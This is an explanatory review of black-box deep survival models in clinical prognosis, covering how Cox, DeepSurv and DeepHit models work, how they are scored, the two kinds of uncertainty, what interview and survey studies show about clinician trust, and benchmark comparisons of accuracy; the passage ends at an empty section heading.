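# Black-box deep survival models in clinical prognosis: opacity, trust, and the interpretability and uncertainty remedies

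## How a survival model makes a prognosis, and what makes one opaque

A survival model predicts the time until an event, such as death or the return of a cancer. Doctors use these predictions to tell patients what to expect and to weigh one treatment against another. The standard survival model is the Cox model, a form of regression that dates from 1972. In the past decade, researchers have added many deep survival models, in which a neural network computes the prediction. *Deep learning for survival analysis* (Wiegrebe, Kopper and colleagues, 2024) reviews 61 methods, most of them developed since the late 2010s.

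Papers on deep survival models often say that clinicians and patients do not trust the models, or do not use them, because nobody can follow how the inputs become a prognosis or tell how certain the prognosis is. This complaint combines several claims, and distinguishing them takes some knowledge of how the models work.

### Censoring, survival and hazard

Follow-up rarely lasts until every patient has had the event. Some patients move away, and most studies end while many participants are still alive. Data for these patients are censored, which means the record shows only that the event had not happened by a certain date.

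Ordinary regression has no good way to handle censoring. Suppose two of five patients die, after one and three years, and the other three are alive at their last visits, after two, five and six years. An analyst who drops those three gets a mean survival of 2 years, and one who counts the last visit as a death gets 3.4 years. The true mean must be higher than both, because all three lived past their last visits. Katzman, Shaham and colleagues (2018) warn in *DeepSurv* that discarding censored patients causes this bias. Predicting a yes or no outcome, such as "alive at five years", is not much better. The five-year outcome of the patient last seen at two years is unknown, so the two years of known survival go unused. A forecast for any other date also needs a newly trained model, as *A scalable discrete-time survival model for neural networks* points out.

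Survival methods keep the partial information by counting who was still under observation at each death. In the invented group, five patients were at risk at the first death, and four survived. At the second death, in year three, only three were at risk, because the patient last seen at two years was no longer counted, and two survived. Multiplying 4/5 by 2/3 gives a 53% chance of living beyond three years. This is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which describes the group as a whole and ignores all differences between its members.

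A survival model estimates the survival function, S(t), which is the probability of being event-free beyond time t. The hazard, h(t), is the rate of the event at time t among those still event-free. Either function determines the other. Adding up the hazard from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard, H(t), and S(t) = exp(−H(t)). For example, a constant hazard of 0.0446 a year adds up to 0.223 over five years, so the probability of being event-free beyond five years is exp(−0.223), or about 0.80.

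### A prognosis worked by hand

The Cox model gives each patient a hazard of this form:

h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, the hazard for a reference patient whose variables are all zero. It can vary over time in any way. Each x is one of the patient's variables, and each b is its weight. The hazard ratio, exp(b), is the fixed factor by which a one-unit increase in the variable multiplies the hazard.

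To find the weights, the fitting procedure compares each patient who died with everyone still at risk on the day of that death. It favors weights that give the patient who died a large share of the group's total risk. Censored patients stay in these comparisons until their last visit. The procedure then estimates the baseline from the number of deaths at each time.

Suppose the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving five years. A second patient is older (hazard ratio 1.5) and has a tumor that has spread (hazard ratio 2.0), so their hazard is 1.5 × 2.0 = 3 times as high. Their cumulative hazard also triples, from 0.223 to 0.669. This is equivalent to raising the baseline survival to the third power, so the second patient's chance of surviving five years is 0.80³ = 0.51, or 51%. In general, a patient's survival function is the baseline function raised to the power exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂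 + …) (Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues, 2024, *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*).

A reader can work out how each variable affects this forecast with a calculator. Without the spread, survival would be 0.80 to the power 1.5, or 0.72. Without the extra age, it would be 0.80², or 0.64. The factor for spread is 2.0 in every patient, and a variable with a weight of zero has no effect, a point that Chen (2024) uses in *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* to explain why the Cox model is easy to interpret. A model is readable in this sense when its own structure shows how each variable affects the prediction.

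The Cox model's readability has limits, though. In the example, a hazard ratio of 2.0 lowers survival from 0.80 to 0.64, but people can easily misread it as halving survival. Langbein and colleagues note that statisticians have questioned how interpretable hazard ratios are, even when all the assumptions of the Cox model hold. The ratio also describes how the model uses a variable, not what the variable does to the patient. Chen remarks that a decision tree is easy to interpret only while it has few leaves, and a Cox model with thousands of gene measurements would presumably be hard to interpret too.

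### Putting a network in place of the sum

The Cox model assumes that the variables' effects add up inside the exponential. If age matters more once a tumor has spread, the analyst has to suspect it and add a term for it, and the number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of variables.

In 1995 David Faraggi and Richard Simon replaced the sum with the output of a small neural network, which had one hidden layer of two or three nodes. It did no better than the ordinary Cox model. Katzman and colleagues returned to the idea with a deeper network and modern training methods and called the result DeepSurv. The patient's variables enter at one end, pass through several layers of weighted sums and nonlinear functions, and come out as a single number, the log-risk f(x). Everything else in the Cox formula stays:

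h(t | x) = h₀(t) × exp(f(x))

The fitting procedure also stays nearly the same, with the network's output where the sum used to be.

Suppose a DeepSurv model gives the older patient with spread a log-risk of 1.10. Since exp(1.10) is 3.0, the forecast is again 0.51. For three other invented patients, the network gives a log-risk of 0 with neither risk factor, 0.2 with age alone, and 0.5 with spread alone. Age therefore adds 0.2 in a patient without spread (a hazard ratio of 1.22) and 0.6 in a patient with spread (a hazard ratio of 1.82), so it no longer has a single hazard ratio. The amount of the 1.10 due to age also depends on the order in which the factors are counted. It is 0.2 if age is counted before spread and 0.6 if it is counted after.

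A network with two yes-or-no variables is easy to inspect, because a table with four rows shows its output for every possible input. With twenty such variables, the table needs more than a million rows. The heart-transplant records used in one early test of a deep survival model had 50 variables, 17 of them numeric. Anyone with the model file can print every weight, but no single weight corresponds to age or to spread. A reader therefore cannot look up the size or direction of a variable's effect, whether that effect depends on other variables, or whether the model ignores the variable altogether. To learn any of these things, someone has to run the network on many inputs and summarize the outputs.

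Katzman and colleagues wanted their network to recommend treatments, so they ran each patient's data through it twice, once under each treatment, and subtracted one log-risk from the other. A Cox model without interaction terms gives the same difference for every patient, so it would recommend the same treatment to everyone. The network can make personal recommendations because its difference can vary between patients, but this also means that a reader has no single number to check.

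Like the Cox model, DeepSurv gives each patient one risk score and keeps the ratio between two patients' hazards constant over time. Chen shows that all the survival curves are then powers of one baseline curve and can never cross, although real curves sometimes do. Langbein and colleagues simulated 3,000 patients on a treatment that protects at first and harms later, as a harsh but effective therapy might. A Cox model could not represent the reversal, but a random survival forest, which averages many decision trees, captured it.

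Lee, Zame and colleagues dropped the constraint in *DeepHit* in 2018. (The Cox model assumes a constant ratio of hazards, although the paper describes it as assuming a constant hazard.) DeepHit divides time into intervals, months in their tests, and the network gives a probability that the event falls in each one. Where several causes of death compete, it gives a probability for each cause in each interval. The probabilities sum to 1. With yearly intervals, the output for the patient in the example might be 0.05, 0.08, 0.12, 0.13 and 0.11 for the first five years. These add up to 0.49, so five-year survival is again 0.51. Training rewards the network for putting high probability on what happened to each patient, with censored patients counted as alive up to their last visit. A second term penalizes it for ranking pairs of patients in the wrong order.

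| What the model itself shows | Cox model | DeepSurv | DeepHit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A survival curve for the patient | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One risk score, valid at all times | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fixed hazard ratio between two patients | Yes | Yes | No |
| A fixed hazard ratio for each variable | Yes | No | No |

Most methods in the field are based on these two designs or close relatives. Wiegrebe and colleagues class 26 of their 61 methods as extensions of the Cox model and 19 as discrete-time methods like DeepHit. An older design gives the network time as one more input. *Neural Networks for Survival Prediction in Medicine Using Prognostic Factors*, a review of 24 studies, found both this design and the one with an output for each interval. Some models take scans or written notes as input, and a weight for each pixel or word would mean little to a reader.

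Opacity also comes in degrees and depends on what one wants to know about the model. Chen describes a Cox model in which a few chosen variables keep ordinary weights while a network handles the rest, so a doctor could read the hazard ratio for treatment but not the effects of the variables in the network.

### How researchers score the predictions

Survival models are usually scored by the C-index, the share of comparable patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order. In a patient version of Chen's device example, Ann dies after 2 years, Bob dies after 10, and Carl was alive when last seen at 6. Ann died before both men, so those two pairs are comparable. Bob and Carl can't be compared because nobody knows whether Carl outlived Bob. A model that puts Ann at higher risk than Bob but at lower risk than Carl ranks one of the two pairs correctly, for a C-index of 0.5. Random guessing also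 averages 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1. For models like DeepHit, which have no single risk score, researchers use a version that compares the two patients' predicted survival at the time of the first death.

Halving every survival probability a model predicts would leave its C-index unchanged, because the C-index measures only the order of the predictions. In *The C-index illusion*, da Silva and Alvares (2026) found a mild case of inaccurate probabilities outside medicine. They rebuilt a published model of hard-drive failure with a reported C-index of 0.958, which is close to perfect. Their version failed a test of its probabilities, and the observed risk exceeded the average prediction by 1.2 percentage points at 12 months and 2.1 points at 36 months. These gaps are small, and the test used the model's own training data, so the case shows that a high C-index can hide such errors but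 not how large they usually are. Even a large error would go undetected in most papers. In *Position*, Lillelund, Qi and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers heavily overuse concordance measures. They surveyed 92 papers from 2023 to 2025 and, according to da Silva and Alvares, found that the great majority reported only the C-index. The DeepSurv and DeepHit papers also evaluated their models by concordance.

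Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies, which the C-index does not measure. If a model gives many patients a 0.51 probability of surviving five years, about 51% of them should be alive at five years. A common test, D-calibration, checks the whole survival curve at once. It takes the survival probability the model predicted for each patient at the time that patient died. In a calibrated model, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Calibration alone is not enough, because a model that predicted the whole group's Kaplan–Meier curve for every patient would be well calibrated but could not distinguish between patients.

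The integrated Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration. At a given time, it squares the difference between the predicted survival probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the patient is alive and 0 if dead. A forecast of 0.51 scores 0.24 if the patient lives and 0.26 if the patient dies. The integrated score averages these values over patients and then over time, and lower is better. Censoring leaves some outcomes unknown, and the usual remedy is to give extra weight to patients whose outcomes are known. If 80% are still under observation at five years, each of those alive counts as 1.25 patients. In its standard form, this weighting works only if dropping out is unrelated to patients' characteristics. If sicker patients leave the study more often, the score can be misleading.

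For models that give a range, coverage is how often the true value falls inside it. For example, 95% intervals for survival time should contain the actual time for about 95 patients in 100. Wide intervals can achieve this easily, so coverage means little unless the width is also reported. The check is only partial for censored patients, because their actual survival times are unknown. Intervals around a probability are even harder to check, because researchers can observe whether a patient lives or dies but not the patient's true probability. They can test these intervals directly only in simulations, where they set the true probability themselves.

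### One patient, two kinds of uncertainty

The patient discussed earlier had a predicted five-year survival of 0.51. Riley, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, suggest that doctors explain such a figure by saying that, of 100 people with the same characteristics, about 51 would be alive after five years and 49 would not. Nobody can say which group this patient will be in. This is aleatory uncertainty, the variation in outcomes that would remain even if the model had data on a million more patients with the same variables recorded. A new blood test might split the 100 into better and worse groups, but the model would then be estimating a different probability. *Predicting Adverse Health Outcomes in Long-Term Survivors of a Childhood Cancer* objects to calling such a number the patient's own chance, since it describes the group.

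The second uncertainty concerns the 0.51 itself. If the researchers had recruited a different sample of the same size, the model might have given 0.44 or 0.58. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more data could reduce it. Riley and colleagues show an example from CRASH, a logistic regression model for head injury that does not predict survival time. It estimates one hypothetical patient's risk of death or severe disability at 0.59, with a 95% interval from 0.477 to 0.693. They note that an interval from 0.081 to 0.891 would cast doubt on whether the model could inform a decision for that person. They also show simulated logistic regression models trained on between 50 and 5,000 people. In the smaller samples, the plausible risks for one individual often ranged from 0 to 1.

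The problem also occurs in large datasets when a patient is unusual. *Bayesian network-based risk stratification of allergic sensitization using NHANES population data* describes an allergy model that does not use survival times. Its intervals widened sharply for a combination of test results that only 36 participants had.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If the interval around 0.51 is narrow, the patient's odds are close to even, and more research of the same sort will not help. If it is wide, the doctor may want to look elsewhere for evidence. Epistemic uncertainty can also change the estimate itself. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would accept a prostate biopsy if his cancer risk were 0.05 or more. The fitted equation put his risk at 0.051, but averaging over the uncertainty in its weights put it at 0.047, so he would decline the biopsy.

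### Reasons and error ranges

Huang, Xing and colleagues (2024), in *Evidential time-to-event prediction with calibrated uncertainty quantification*, make the usual complaint that users cannot see how deep survival models reach their predictions, which limits patients' and clinicians' trust in them. They list Bayesian methods as an existing response, saying that these enhance interpretability and quantify uncertainty. They propose a network that reports both kinds of uncertainty.

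This groups together things that a doctor would experience differently. Suppose the doctor asks why the forecast is 0.51. With a readable model, the doctor can find the reason in the model's own structure, where age multiplies the hazard by 1.5 and spread multiplies it by 2.0. With a network, a second procedure can compute an explanation after training, for instance by changing the inputs and watching the output. It might credit 0.4 of the log-risk to age and 0.7 to spread. That explanation may not match what the network does, as the earlier example suggests, where age was credited with either 0.2 or 0.6. An uncertainty estimate would be "0.51, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.60", which is useful but gives no reason for the forecast.

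Each can exist without the others. The CRASH calculator shows an interval beside its estimate, while IMPACT, another prognostic tool for head injury, does not. Adding an interval to IMPACT would not make its calculation easier or harder to follow, and an opaque network with an excellent interval is still opaque. The Bayesian work that Huang and colleagues cite for interpretability includes averaging over several Cox models. Its readability seems to come from the Cox models, and its account of uncertainty from the averaging.

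### What "trust" can mean

The other half of the complaint, that opacity limits trust, is a claim about people. Huang and colleagues did not test it, and they cite only their own earlier conference paper for it. In the same article, they also make a different claim, that a lack of confidence in the predictions limits adoption.

Studies of trust measure at least three things. Stated trust is what people report, such as a rating of 6 out of 7 on a questionnaire. Use is whether a doctor opens the tool, or changes a forecast after seeing the tool's prediction. Appropriate reliance means following a prediction when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

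If a model is right in eight cases out of ten, a doctor who always follows it shows high trust and full use but makes two errors. A more skeptical colleague who follows it in those eight cases and correctly overrides it in the other two uses it less, and may well report less trust, but makes no errors. An explanation that persuaded the colleague to follow the model in all ten cases would increase trust and use but harm two patients.

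Appropriate reliance matters most to patients, but it is the hardest to measure for a prognosis because one patient's death does not show that a survival forecast of 0.51 was wrong. Researchers must either compare doctors' final estimates with outcomes across many patients or use test cases in which they have planted errors.

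## What literature reviews, surveys and interviews say about opacity and trust

Most researchers who publish a deep survival model do not explain how it reaches its predictions. Wiegrebe and colleagues reviewed 61 methods from work up to the end of 2022 and credited only nine with some built-in interpretability. They report that the developers of five others computed explanations after training. They mention neither for the remaining 47 methods (77%).

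Only three of the nine come close to being readable. Like the partly readable Cox model that Chen describes, they keep ordinary regression weights for only some variables. Four others tie parts of the network to biology, for instance by making each node in one layer represent a known group of interacting genes. This may help a biologist, but a doctor could not use it to trace one patient's forecast. The last two offer partial clues, such as the weight the network gives each variable when it processes a patient's data.

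One likely reason for the low numbers is that explanation tools for survival models came late. The survival versions of LIME and SHAP, two popular explanation methods, date from 2020 and 2022. Langbein and colleagues later had to adapt several other standard methods to survival models because nobody else had. Anyone with a trained model can still add an explanation afterwards, but developers have not made the code public for 25 of the 61 methods.

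Researchers who apply deep survival networks to a particular disease do not always study how to interpret them. Bice and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-based survival analysis for brain metastasis patients*, found that DeepSurv predicted survival better than the standard regression method in patients whose cancer had spread to the brain. They call the difficulty of interpreting deep learning a weakness, say that studying it is beyond the scope of their work, and recommend using the network alongside traditional methods.

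*DySurv*, which presents a network that forecasts risk for intensive care patients, also concedes that the network is opaque, but it adds a check called permutation importance. The check shuffles one variable's values among the patients and measures how much worse the predictions become. The paper uses it to list the ten most important variables in each of two hospital databases. *Risk stratification for adjuvant radiotherapy in pathologic T3N0 rectal cancer*, which describes another DeepSurv model, uses SHAP to split predictions into contributions from each variable, then summarizes the contributions across patients. Lists like these can reveal that a model relies on something absurd, but they do not tell a doctor why a particular patient received a given forecast.

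Explanations can also be missing for models other than neural networks. *Systematic review of prognostic models in Parkinson's disease* covers 25 studies, three of which used machine learning methods based on decision trees, and none of those three reported which predictors mattered most. When researchers do provide explanations, they usually compute them after building the model. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a review that covers diagnosis as well as prognosis, found that only 21 of 371 studies used a model designed to be interpretable.

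It is harder to count how many methods report error ranges. Wiegrebe and colleagues compare methods on five dimensions, including interpretability but not uncertainty. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) repeats an earlier judgment that most machine learning methods in recent medical research neglect the model's uncertainty, but gives no figure.

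### Where the claim about trust comes from

The usual complaint about deep survival models is that they are opaque and that this makes clinicians and patients distrust them. The models are mostly opaque, but the papers that repeat the complaint offer much weaker support for the claim about distrust.

Huang and colleagues make five statements about why clinicians do not trust or use survival models. In two, they blame a lack of interpretability for the limited use of neural networks and of support vector machines, an older machine learning method. In two more, they blame uncertain predictions and a lack of confidence in them. They cite a reference only for the fifth, which is about opacity and trust.

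That reference is to *An evidential time-to-event prediction model based on Gaussian random fuzzy numbers* (Huang, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a short conference paper by the same group. It introduces an earlier version of their model and compares its accuracy with that of six other models on two breast cancer datasets. It includes no surveys of or interviews with clinicians or patients, and it does not discuss trust or opacity. The claim may still be true, but this paper does not support it.

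Other papers on survival models and cancer AI make related claims, with varying support. The DySurv developers say that opacity raises concerns about trustworthiness, but give no reference. *A systematic evaluation of explainable AI methods*, which concerns networks that predict cancer survival from gene activity, cites three references for its statement that the black box severely compromises trustworthiness. However, trustworthiness is whether a model deserves trust, which can differ from whether clinicians trust it. *Application of explainable artificial intelligence integrating with electronic health record in oncology* states that opacity impedes clinician trust itself, as well as regulatory approval and safe deployment, and cites three references for all of these effects together.

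Bice and colleagues attribute the popularity of an existing calculator for brain metastases among doctors to its being online and easy to use, and they want future deep learning tools to be just as accessible. This too is an assertion, but it shows that distrust is not the only possible reason for low use of a model.

The claim that opacity undermines trust is better supported outside survival modeling. Kelly and colleagues cite a scoping review by Hassan, Kushniruk and Borycki that identified lack of trust as a major barrier to AI in healthcare. The review lists transparency among the things that help, along with reliability and a fit with clinical reasoning. Finding out whether the same holds for survival forecasts would require asking the people who would give or receive them.

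### What people raise without prompting

Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 patients, 14 caregivers and 15 neurosurgeons in the United States between February and October 2025 for *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*. Glioblastoma is an aggressive brain cancer with a median survival of 9 to 16 months.

The interviewers described a machine learning model, still under development, that predicts life expectancy and quality of life. They said that it uses a brain scan and other facts such as age and tumor size, that its accuracy for life expectancy was 90%, and that doctors could consult its output when planning treatment. They then asked what benefits and concerns people saw in using it. The table shows how many people raised each concern about using the model for prognosis.

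| Concern | Patients (13) | Caregivers (14) | Neurosurgeons (15) | All (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output that is inaccurate or does not apply to the patient | 6 | 6 | 10 | 22 |
| Loss of hope | 5 | 7 | 1 | 13 |
| Experimental stage of the model | 5 | 6 | 0 | 11 |
| General reservations or distrust | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |
| Neurosurgeons relying on it too much | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Confusion for patients and families | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
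| Biased view of the treatment plan | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

(The text of the article gives eight patients, not six, as worried about errors.)

None of the categories is about opacity, and Parsons and colleagues don't report it among the reasons for "general reservations or distrust". Some patients found computers less credible than human reasoning, and others believed that only God knows how long a person will live. Caregivers mentioned media portrayals of AI and the loss of human contact. Two caregivers asked for transparency, by which they meant that the surgeon should be open about relying on the model.

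One of the 42 people, a neurosurgeon, clearly asked for the model's reasons. This surgeon would want to know why if the algorithm's recommendation differed from their own plan, especially if it recommended more aggressive surgery. By comparison, 22 people worried about accuracy, 13 about hope and eight about displaced judgment.

These counts probably understate the interest in explanations. The interviewers also asked what neurosurgeons should know before using the model and how to handle disagreements with it, but Parsons and colleagues plan to report those answers in later papers. Concerns about accuracy can also include concerns about opacity, because a surgeon who cannot see how a model reached its forecast has fewer ways to catch a mistake. Still, most participants, who had heard about the model's inputs and accuracy but little about how it worked, did not bring up how it worked. Despite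 the opacity, all 13 patients, 13 of the 14 caregivers and 10 of the 15 neurosurgeons named at least one benefit of the model for prognosis.

An explanation would not help much with some of the concerns. One neurosurgeon described a young man with a tumor deep in the brain and the worst genetic markers. Most hospitals would not have operated, but this surgeon did, and the man lived for more than two years. The surgeon guessed that an algorithm would have predicted three to eight months, which would have ruled out surgery and made the forecast come true. An interpretable model could make the same mistake, and it would only show that the bad markers lowered the forecast, which the surgeon already knew.

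The participants' main worry, that the output might be wrong, is reasonable. *Enhancing Patient Outcome Prediction Through Deep Learning With Sequential Diagnosis Codes* reviewed 84 deep learning studies and found that only seven had tested their models on data from outside the training distribution, such as a different period or place. *A Systematic Review on Machine Learning Techniques for Survival Analysis in Cancer* found 11 studies with no validation and nine in which the researchers had picked their variables using the whole dataset, including the patients they later tested the model on, which makes a model look better than it is. One neurosurgeon in the glioblastoma study similarly said that even 130 patients could not represent the variety of the disease.

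Family doctors in training had somewhat different worries. *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation* (Postill, Dent and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 18 residents in Canada about a hypothetical AI tool that could accurately predict how many weeks a patient had left to live. The researchers grouped the answers under 17 main headings but did not report how many residents raised each one. Only one heading concerns understanding how AI works. Others cover errors, privacy, the harm a precise forecast might do to a patient, and signs a doctor notices in person, such as frailty or labored breathing.

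One resident asked for training on how AI "comes up with the factors that go into its decisions", so as to explain it to patients. The resident was asking for general education more than for the reasons behind a particular forecast. Many of the residents knew little about the technology and often assumed that all AI resembled ChatGPT. Even an interpretable Cox model might be as opaque to them as a neural network until somebody taught them to read it.

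### What clinicians say when asked about explanations

The findings differ when researchers raise the subject of explanations themselves. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support*, Darla, Miltz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at a health system in Atlanta in early 2025, most of whom worked in intensive care or emergency departments. The survey covered AI in clinical care generally, not survival models. Forty-five respondents (79%) agreed with the statement "Understanding AI outputs increases trust", and all 57 rated transparency as important or very important.

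The 79% is easy to overinterpret. Darla and colleagues take the statement to be about how AI generates its outputs, but a respondent could also take it to be about knowing what an output means, for example that 0.51 is a probability of surviving five years. The survey also did not ask anyone to give up accuracy or time for an explanation, or to choose between an explanation and evidence that the model works. The same number of respondents, 45, agreed that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk, so many must have wanted both more reason to trust AI and less dependence on it.

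Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights. Darla and colleagues see the gap of 32 percentage points between this figure and the 79% as a sign that trust depends on transparency. The gap doesn't show this, because the two statements are about different things. A clinician may believe that understanding helps and still doubt AI's reliability for another reason, such as bad data. Several clinicians gave that reason in the interviews that accompanied the survey, including an emergency physician who complained about the amount of garbage in recorded vital signs.

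About 75% of the survey's respondents said they would trust AI recommendations for a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% would for a critically ill patient in intensive care. The questions varied the patient but not how much the AI revealed about its reasoning, so opacity alone cannot explain the difference. The stakes probably matter more, although opacity may bother clinicians more when a mistake could kill someone.

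Eleven clinicians compared mock alerts for a tool that recommends which intravenous fluid to give an infected patient. Seven preferred the alert with a fuller explanation and a link to the supporting study. That alert gave the medical evidence for the recommendation rather than explaining how the algorithm had classified the patient. Eight preferred an alert that did not mention AI, and one physician said people were tired of the term. The alerts in each pair differed in several ways, so these preferences are only suggestive. Some of the researchers also worked on the clinical trial of this tool, which gave them a stake in its acceptance.

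Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, went further and showed clinicians computed explanations. They interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units in 2024. The model warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate, so it is not a survival model in the sense used here. For each of two patients, the participants saw a correct alert with two explanations from different methods, each listing three main factors. For one patient, the first method ranked the vital sign that had set off the alarm first, and the second method left it out.

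The clinicians were not very troubled by such conflicts, as long as the alert was right. They valued explanations most for complex or unfamiliar cases, and some thought that junior staff needed them more. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations are critical for building initial trust and matter less as users gain experience with a tool.

This is plausible, but the study did not follow anyone over time. Eleven participants had used decision support tools, none driven by AI, and the other three had not used any computer-based tool, so their views on how trust would develop were predictions. Explanations would be most valuable for helping clinicians notice wrong alerts, but the study cannot show whether they do this because both example alerts were correct.

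The open and the prompted interviews therefore give different impressions of how much opacity matters. Part of the difference must come from the questions. Few people would say they do not care about transparency when an interviewer asks about it, and few people facing a terminal illness would think of it first when the question is open. The samples also differ. Patients and caregivers, who made up most of the glioblastoma study, would normally rely on a doctor to judge the model for them, and several said so. The neurosurgeons are a better comparison for the intensive care staff, but only one of the 15 asked for the model's reasons. On this evidence, clinicians welcome explanations when offered but seldom name the lack of one as their main objection.

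### Wanting to know how sure the model is

An error range addresses the fear of a wrong forecast more directly than an explanation does, and there are signs that people want one. A patient in the glioblastoma study would have asked about the model, "What is the success rate?" Several patients and caregivers said they would have more confidence in the model once it had a track record. Some neurosurgeons worried about the patients for whom the model would be wrong. An accuracy of 90% doesn't identify those patients, but an uncertainty estimate for each patient might at least flag the riskier forecasts. Another neurosurgeon wanted to give families a range of survival for their own case, because the published figures vary so much.

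Some residents in the Canadian study liked the hypothetical tool because it offered certainty. One imagined everyone accepting that "this is the week it's going to happen" and preparing for the death together. No model can provide that certainty, because even a perfect survival model would leave aleatory uncertainty in place. Postill and colleagues recommend predicting a range of time instead of an exact number of weeks, partly to address concerns about accuracy. A range would reflect the uncertainty better, but it might appeal less to doctors who were hoping for a date.

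Kelly and colleagues let psychologists at a Danish online clinic for depression, panic disorder and phobias try a model that displays its uncertainty. The model uses a patient's questionnaire answers to estimate how likely each of four treatments is to be the right one; it does not predict survival. For each treatment, a violin plot (a shape that is wider where the model assigns more probability) shows the estimate and its uncertainty. A narrow peak means fairly low uncertainty. The screen also lists the answers that count for and against each treatment.

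According to Kelly and colleagues, the plots supported the psychologists' trust because they matched the ambiguity that the psychologists expected in such decisions. This is the most direct evidence here that clinicians like to see a model's confidence, but it has limits. The records were synthetic, and the psychologists saw the uncertainty and the explanations on the same screen, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Kelly had introduced the model in an earlier paper and was one of the two researchers who analyzed the interviews. The psychologists also wanted continuing data on the model's performance, and they trusted it only for low-risk uses, such as screening before a clinical interview, which is very different from forecasting death.

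### Distrust among people who already use AI

In all five studies, people commented on a tool they were not using to make real prognoses. The glioblastoma model was still in development, the Canadian tool was imaginary, and the others used mock alerts, a prototype and synthetic records. The samples were also small and partly self-selected. Every patient and caregiver in the glioblastoma study was white, and most came from a single treatment center. Darla and colleagues could not calculate a response rate because they recruited through flyers and word of mouth as well as mailing lists.

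The main problem is that stated trust may be a poor guide to use, and larger samples would not solve it. There is a hint of this in the Atlanta survey, where 22 of the 57 respondents had already used AI in clinical practice, 16 of them at least weekly. Yet 12 of the 22 named a lack of trust in AI recommendations as a barrier to adoption, so at least six people cited distrust while using AI every week. The same number of the 22 named insufficient training as named distrust, and seven named disruption to their work.

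Doctors might also do the reverse and ignore a prognostic model that they don't particularly distrust. Two of the neurosurgeons thought their colleagues might disregard the glioblastoma model because surgeons already trust their experience and guidelines. If they are right, making the model transparent would remove an objection that few surgeons had raised without addressing the main reason for ignoring it.

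## How much accuracy a readable model gives up, on benchmark data

In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* (2019), Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, proposes that nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision when a readable model predicts about as well. Rudin argues that a carefully built readable model usually does so when the data are a table of meaningful variables, such as age and tumor size. Rudin also argues that a computed explanation of a network must be wrong in places, because an explanation that matched the network everywhere could replace it.

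Researchers can test Rudin's claim about accuracy, but her examples were mostly yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, so survival models need separate tests. If the claim holds for them too, many of the problems with opaque prognoses are avoidable; otherwise, doctors who insist on a readable model have to accept less accurate forecasts.

### Neutral comparisons on tables of data

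People who invent a model usually test it themselves and want it to win, so comparisons by researchers with no new model to promote are more reliable. In *A Large-Scale Neutral Comparison Study of Survival Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, Burk, Zobolas and colleagues (2024) compared 19 models on 34 datasets, each with at least 100 events and fewer variables than patients. They tuned the models once for the C-index and once for the integrated Brier score, and invited the software's maintainers to comment on the settings.

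No model ranked significantly better than the plain Cox model on either measure, though four had a better average rank on the C-index and two on the Brier score.

This is weaker evidence against networks than it looks, because the comparison did not include any. Burk and colleagues left out DeepSurv and DeepHit because they could not run them reliably in their test system. Their method also favored simple models on large datasets, because they gave any model that crashed or ran out of time the score of the whole group's Kaplan–Meier curve. All four kinds of random survival forest failed this way on a dataset of 26,574 people, while the Cox model never failed.

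In *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You*, Dening, Kavak and colleagues (2026) filled several of these gaps by testing ten methods, five of them neural, on 49 datasets with between 26 and 100,000 records. For small and mid-sized datasets, they recommend a penalized Cox model as the default. This model shrinks the weights and sets many of them to zero to avoid fitting noise. It still has one weight per variable, so it is as readable as an ordinary Cox model. On datasets with 5,000 records or more, DeepHit rose from near the bottom of the ranking to the top, and DeepHit, DeepSurv and the tree-based method XGBoost consistently beat the Cox models.

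Given their own advice about smaller datasets, Dening and colleagues go too far in concluding that the Cox model only seemed competitive because earlier tests were too narrow. Only nine of their 49 datasets have 5,000 records or more, and three of those cover loans, hard drives and music-service subscribers. On the other hand, they ran every model without graphics processors and under a 15-hour limit, and they acknowledge that such constraints especially disadvantaged the networks.

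Rankings also don't show how large the differences are. Mastroleo, Archetti and colleagues (2026), in *SurvKAN*, tested eight models on ten medical datasets. One of the models was their own, but they had less of a stake in how the other seven compared. Averaging their published scores gives a C-index of 0.696 for the Cox model, 0.703 for DeepHit and 0.705 for DeepSurv. Replacing the Cox model with DeepSurv would correctly order about one more pair of patients in every 100. The average integrated Brier scores were also nearly equal, at 0.149 for the Cox model and DeepHit and 0.148 for DeepSurv. A random survival forest did better than all three, at 0.143.

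Even these small differences are uncertain. On one breast cancer dataset, the 95% interval for the Cox model's C-index ran from 0.576 to 0.706, so a study of a single dataset can easily rank a model first by chance. *Benchmarking Classical, Machine Learning, and Bayesian Survival Models for Clinical Prediction* (Gómez-Méndez, Phromsiri and colleagues, 2025) found that DeepSurv predicted best on one dataset, but this is weak evidence that it would do so on another. In the benchmark by Dening and colleagues, unexplained differences between datasets accounted for 67% of the variation in the C-index, while the choice of model, the tuning and the measured features of the datasets together accounted for 23%.

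### Good rankings with poor probabilities

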